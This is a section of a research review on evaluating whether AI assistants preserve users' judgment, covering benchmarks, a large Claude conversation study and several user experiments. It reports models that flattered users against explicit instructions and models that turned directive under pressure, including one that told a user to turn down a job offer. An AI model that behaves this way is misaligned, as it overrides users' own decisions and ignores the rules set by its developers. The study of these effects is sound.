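A calculator does only the calculation a person enters, whereas a search summary can give readers a conclusion before they have formed their own. The reassuring classroom results therefore apply best to narrow tools used on demand, alongside regular practice.

Turn-by-turn directions are a closer match to preemptive guidance. The driver asks for a route, but each instruction then arrives unasked, usually before the driver has thought about the junction. Avoiding the help also takes effort in both cases, because the spoken directions continue unless someone turns them off.

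However, drivers get better feedback than people who read AI answers. A driver whose app sends them down a closed road discovers the mistake within minutes. Someone who reads a wrong summary about a medicine may never find out, and so may not learn which answers need checking. Calculator users get less feedback than drivers, but calculators are almost always right if the user presses the correct keys, so trusting them uncritically rarely does much harm.

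AI assistants also cover far more kinds of task. Researchers can test navigation with a maze and arithmetic with a page of sums, but someone may use the same assistant for recipes, tax rules and a letter to a landlord. They may do each task too rarely to have had much skill to lose. All these tasks require people to judge whether an answer is good enough to act on, so a long-term study could give participants unfamiliar questions in several subjects and record whether they find independent evidence, spot contradictions and admit when they don't know.

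## Scoring preserved user judgment in evaluations of assistants

Developers can evaluate how an assistant affects people's judgment by scoring its replies or measuring what its users do. Scoring replies is much cheaper, because one language model can play the user and another can mark the transcript. But people may respond to the same reply very differently, so a good score doesn't show that users thought for themselves.

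### Benchmarks that score replies

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models on six behaviours, including asking clarifying questions, leaving important decisions to the user and encouraging learning. A language model wrote 500 test messages for each behaviour, and another scored each reply by deducting points from ten. In the test of encouraging learning, for example, a reply lost seven points for giving the final answer and four for asking no guiding questions.

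Average scores ranged from 24% for asking clarifying questions to 42% for not steering people away from their stated values. When a simulated user asked for a decision, such as whether to quit a job, the typical reply expressed hesitation but still recommended a course of action. Anthropic's models scored highest of any developer's on leaving such decisions to the user (60%) but lowest on respecting stated values (25%), so no single ranking describes a developer well. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

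Sturgeon and colleagues also asked 468 people to mark 900 of the replies. The model's marks agreed with the people's average at 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A single person's marks agreed with the average of the others at only 0.32. The model therefore did reasonably well, but people disagree a lot about which replies support a user's agency.

Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) used longer conversations in a newer benchmark, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. They ran 48,540 simulated conversations of up to six exchanges with ten recent models, each testing for either a desirable or a harmful behaviour. Across all subjects, models showed the desirable behaviour 69% of the time and avoided the harmful one 53% of the time. For learning and skill development, the figures were 46% and 16%.

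In one conversation, GPT-5.6 Terra helped a user compare a secure job with an offer in another city. It began by asking questions and suggesting a way to weigh the options. When the user became frustrated and demanded an answer, it wrote "Turn down this offer", and it returned to discussing trade-offs only when challenged. A benchmark that scored only the first or last reply would have missed this switch to telling the user what to do.

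The simulated users had instructions to persist when a model deflected them. Reviewers judged that 71% of a sample of conversations put significant or extreme pressure on the model, so the models may fail less often with ordinary users. However, in a small test without the adversarial instructions, the failure rate fell only from 40% to 36%, which could be due to chance.

*Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on messages from real counselling clients, and reviewers with clinical training scored a sample of the replies. Directive passages roughly doubled between the first and sixth turns. Some of this increase may reflect how the conversations developed, since clients often talk about their problem first and what to do about it later. Despite the name of their benchmark, Badawi and colleagues acknowledge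 that they measured patterns in replies, not any weakening of users' abilities.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

The Anthropic study *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to analyse 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The models rated each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe" on three risks: that it could distort the user's beliefs, that the user was handing over moral judgments, and that the user was handing over actions that should express their own values, such as writing to a partner.

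The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. Some people sent messages Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Researchers can find such regrets only when people return to the chat and mention them, so the true number is probably higher.

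Sharma and colleagues checked some of the ratings against human ratings, and more than 95% were within one level. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because rating every conversation "mild" would meet it for all but the severe cases.

Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe risks more often than to the average conversation. Approval is therefore a poor measure of preserved judgment, as satisfaction was in the search experiments. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show what people would have believed or done without Claude.

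### Why a respectful reply can still replace thinking

The same text gets the same benchmark score whether it appears before or after someone has formed their own answer. A search summary about calf pain that lists several causes, includes caveats about uncertainty and suggests seeing a doctor might score highly. But a reader who sees it before making a guess has still skipped thinking of possible causes themselves.

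An assistant can also leave the final decision to the user after doing everything that leads up to it. If it lists the options, weighs them, recommends one and adds "but it's your choice", the user only has to agree. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) similarly argues that having the final say on whether to use AI-generated work does not by itself give a person control over what that work does.

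Asking questions instead of giving answers doesn't always help either. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) examines conversations from a randomised trial in which people reflected on their careers for four days. Some talked to a GPT-4o agent, and others answered nearly identical questions on a form. In the larger of the trial's two studies, people who used the agent ended up slightly less committed to their plans and more doubtful, and they scored lower on exploring their options in depth.

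The agent was instructed not to flatter people, but it praised them in half of its turns. This praise had no detectable link to any outcome. People whom the agent repeatedly asked to decide ended up with the most doubts. A benchmark might easily penalise the praise and reward the requests, because the requests seem to leave the choice to the user. The requests may not have caused the doubts, since the agent asked again when people hesitated, and people who were already unsure probably hesitated more.

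Transcripts also don't show what people do with a reply. *What the submission does not show* (2026) found that students worked with a language model in different ways on mathematics problems, but mostly submitted something close to the model's solution. A researcher who read only the conversations could therefore reach a different conclusion about how much the students had offloaded than one who read only the submitted work.

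### Scores based on what people do

A simple way to score people's behaviour is to compare it with and without guidance:

score = behaviour with guidance ÷ behaviour without guidance

A score of 100% means that guidance made no difference on average, and 50% means that it halved the behaviour. The following scores use results from experiments described earlier:

| Score | With guidance | Without guidance | Ratio |
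|---|---|---|---|
| **Suspension of judgment:** questions people declined to answer, no money at stake | 1% | 35% | 3% |
| **Suspension of judgment:** the same, with money at stake | 7% | 39% | 18% |
| **Source opening:** clicks per search | 0.38 | 0.61 | 62% |
| **Resistance to wrong advice:** right answers when the advice was wrong | 31.5% | 45.8% | 69% |
| **Unaided solving:** problems solved after the assistant was removed | 71% | 77% | 92% |

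The scores for suspension of judgment come from the film questions, and the score for source opening comes from the Google experiment. In both, people received guidance they had not requested. The last two scores come from the reasoning puzzles and the second fractions experiment, where people chose whether to consult a chatbot, so those scores may not apply to preemptive guidance.

Resistance to wrong advice replaces the override rate here, because people who saw no advice have nothing to override. Researchers should still report the override rate for people who saw the advice.

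A change in overconfidence is clearer as a difference than as a ratio. In the film experiment that measured confidence, people's average confidence exceeded their accuracy by two points without AI and by 66 points with it, a rise of 64 points. The ratio would be 33, but mainly because the gap without AI happened to be close to zero.

Good calibration also means being more confident about right answers than wrong ones. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Designing Against Deskilling* with a statistic equivalent to the probability that a person is more confident in one of their right answers, chosen at random, than in one of their wrong ones. Someone whose confidence was unrelated to whether they were right would score 50%, so a ratio of scores with and without guidance should use only the points above 50%. If people scored 75% without guidance and 60% with it, the ratio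 would be (60 − 50) ÷ (75 − 50), or 40%.

Ratios can mislead when the numbers are small. If people with AI had declined 2% of the film questions instead of 1%, the score would have doubled to 6%, although their behaviour would barely have changed. The ratio also depends on which outcome is counted. In the fractions experiment, the share of problems solved fell to 92% of the comparison group's level, but the share not solved rose to 126% of it (29% against 23%). Researchers should therefore choose the measure in advance and publish both underlying rates.

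### Why the scores should stay separate

A "preserved judgment" score of about 57%, the average of 3%, 62%, 69% and 92%, would not describe any product or group of people. The four percentages come from different people answering film questions, searching Google, solving puzzles and working on fractions. The advice on the film questions was almost always wrong, while Google's summaries are mostly accurate. Even if one group did all these tasks with one assistant, clicking on a source and solving a fraction problem correctly would still measure different things.

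An average can also hide differences between models. Badawi and colleagues combined four groups of behaviours into one risk index from 0 to 1. All five models scored between 0.52 and 0.61 on single replies, although different behaviours contributed to their scores. For assistants that work with someone over time, *ComBodied Agents* (2026) recommends reporting several dimensions of users' agency, including whether the help changed what the person could later do alone.

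The best score is sometimes below 100%, since some answers need no checking. Guidance should also reduce "I don't know" answers when it supplies good evidence. It is therefore more useful to score suspension of judgment separately for questions where the guidance is right and questions where it is wrong. A drop in "I don't know" answers from 35% to 5% would be welcome when the guidance is right but worrying when it is wrong. The score for unaided solving can exceed 100% if an assistant teaches people something.

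### Designs meant to keep people thinking

Maier and colleagues tested whether showing people how much they rely on an assistant would lead them to do more of the work themselves. In August 2026, 704 UK adults practised fractions and then took a test without AI. Most of them had an assistant that gave guidance by default and full answers only when asked. Some also saw a short message after each problem that described how they had used the assistant, explained what this meant for their practice and suggested something to notice about their understanding.

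People who received these messages asked for the full answer on about 12% of problems, compared with 16% for the others who had the assistant. They also got about 66% of the test right, compared with 60%. The messages did not seem to make the work feel harder. Reported mental effort during practice averaged 7.2 out of 9 with the messages alone and 7.6 with the ordinary assistant.

These results are promising but uncertain. Maier and colleagues used one-sided tests because they had predicted the direction of each effect, but both effects would fall just short of significance in a conventional two-sided test (p of about 0.05 and 0.06). People also took the test immediately after practising. Those who had never had the assistant got 65% right, so the messages may have prevented a loss, but they did not produce better results than practising alone.

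In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) tested a design that requires more effort at the start of a task. They had 297 US workers write two professional briefs with AI. For the first brief, a randomly chosen group had to specify their message, reader and goal, then choose an approach and structure, before the AI wrote a draft. Everyone used an ordinary chat window for the second brief.

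The extra steps improved the first brief by 0.09 points on a scale from 1 to 4 when a language model scored it. People who scored a sample of the briefs found an improvement of 0.44 points. They saw the original formatting, which the researchers had removed for the model, so a clearer layout may explain part of the difference. The group that took the extra steps still scored higher on the second brief (by 0.07 points from the model and 0.43 from people) and wrote clearer instructions for the AI.

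However, people with the extra steps spent an average of 27.8 minutes on the first brief, compared with 16.4 minutes for the others. They also reported a higher workload (4.7 against 4.0 out of 10), rated the AI as less helpful and felt less in control. Time and workload were about the same in both groups on the second brief.

Three days later, 65% of those who had used the extra steps could name the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the others. But only 159 people returned for this survey, and remembering a topic is a very basic test of engagement. The researchers did not preregister the study. The AI also wrote much of the text, so better briefs do not necessarily mean better judgment. For the second brief, 37% of those who had used the extra steps still pasted the task's wording into the chat, compared with 44% of the other group.

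A third trial tested whether guidance teaches people to check facts for themselves. In *Althea* (2026), Churina, Jaidka and colleagues recruited 961 US adults to judge news claims. One group saw an AI summary with a verdict and its sources. Another explored the evidence with an AI guide that invited them to form their own judgment along the way. A third group searched for evidence on their own, and a fourth read unrelated news. About ten days later, participants judged five new claims without the AI.

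| | Accuracy in the first session | Accuracy on new claims ten days later |
|---|---|---|
| **AI summary** | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| **Guided exploration** | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| **Own search** | 73.2% | 77.1% |
| **Unrelated news** | 59.1% | 61.4% |

Guided exploration was no better than the summary at either point. This is a warning for benchmarks, because Churina and colleagues based the guide partly on *HumanAgencyBench*'s idea of encouraging learning. People with the guide tried more ways of checking claims, but this did not make them more accurate later. The paper is inconsistent about whether the guide eventually gave a verdict, so it is unclear how much of the final judgment was left to participants.

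The result for people who did their own searches looks impressive but is less reliable. Churina and colleagues recruited this group later instead of assigning people to it at random. Only 46% returned for the second session, compared with 67–75% of the other groups, and they rated that session 3.5 out of 5, lower than any other group did. They had also practised searching in the first session, so some may have looked up the new claims at home, and fact-checkers' verdicts on those claims were easy to find.

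The score for unaided judgment depends greatly on the comparison group, and different groups are reasonable for different questions. People who had used summaries scored 99% as high as people who read unrelated news (60.8 ÷ 61.4), which suggests the summaries did no harm. They scored only 79% as high as people who searched for themselves (60.8 ÷ 77.1), which could mean they missed useful practice.

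### Gaming the scores with pointless friction

If developers are rewarded for high scores, they may make their products more annoying without helping anyone think. For example, a search engine could shorten its summaries so much that people have to open a source to understand them. People would open more sources without necessarily comparing them or catching more mistakes.

A company scored only on how often people use AI could count a drop in use as a success even if users did not benefit. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, some participants earned ten points for a correct answer if they worked alone or asked only for guidance, but one point if they asked for the full answer. They used the assistant less often, but they did not clearly ask for fewer full answers or do better on the test.

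The best protection is to report what the extra effort achieves. Suppose people review 1,000 AI answers, of which 100 are wrong, and normally catch 30 of the errors. A confirmation box that takes five seconds per answer adds 83 minutes in total and helps them catch one more error. A question about the evidence takes 20 seconds per answer but helps them catch 20 more errors. That is about 17 minutes for each extra error caught, so the question is a far better use of their time.

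Researchers should also compare a new design with a delay of the same length. If people catch as many errors when they only wait, the design's question adds nothing. Outside evaluators can make gaming harder by keeping some test questions secret. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers against treating their benchmark as a target. This is sensible because nobody has linked its reply scores to better outcomes for users.

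### When people want to delegate

A low score may also reflect a reasonable choice to delegate. Sharma and colleagues do not treat deference or lost skills as disempowering in themselves. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS can still go where they want. The higher approval for riskier conversations might also mean that some people want to hand decisions over.

The scores are still needed, because someone who delegates a tax calculation wants to know if the answer is wrong. Researchers can ask people in advance which parts of a task they want to do themselves, then report results separately for those parts and the ones they are happy to hand over.

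A product that gives preemptive guidance could let people choose whether to see answers immediately, after a first guess or only on request, and let them choose again after a few weeks of use. Their choices would show which option they prefer, but not whether they can tell when an answer is wrong.

### Measuring without watching everyone

There are good reasons to limit what researchers collect. Detailed records of what people read, click and hesitate over could reveal their health problems, beliefs or performance at work, and an employer might use a "judgment score" to assess staff.

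Sharma and colleagues used software that groups and summarises similar conversations, so researchers can find patterns without reading individual chats. The company still has to process the conversations, however. The self-assessment tool in *PAUSE* (2026) calculates people's scores on their own device and sends nothing back. This is more private, but it leaves researchers with no data to compare.

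A compromise would be to calculate scores on the person's device and, with their consent, send only totals, such as "opened a source for 12 of 40 answers". Researchers need group averages, not a transcript of every search. They can use volunteers for the more intrusive measures, and employers should not have access to individual results.

### What an evaluation should report

At a minimum, an evaluation of preserved judgment should report:

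- what guidance people saw, whether they asked for it, and whether it appeared before or after their own answer
- who took part, how researchers assigned them to groups, and how many people left each group
- what the tasks were, what was at stake, and how often the guidance was right
- the rates with and without guidance behind every ratio, with a margin of error that accounts for repeated answers from the same person
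- separate results for right and wrong guidance, including how often people declined to answer
- how confident people were, and how often they were right
- how people did without the assistant, both immediately and after a delay, and whom the researchers compared them with
- how much time and effort the design required, and how satisfied people were with it
- which parts of the task people wanted to delegate
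- what data the researchers collected, who could see it, and what participants agreed to
- for any scores of the assistant's replies, the model version, the marking rules and how well the marker agreed with people
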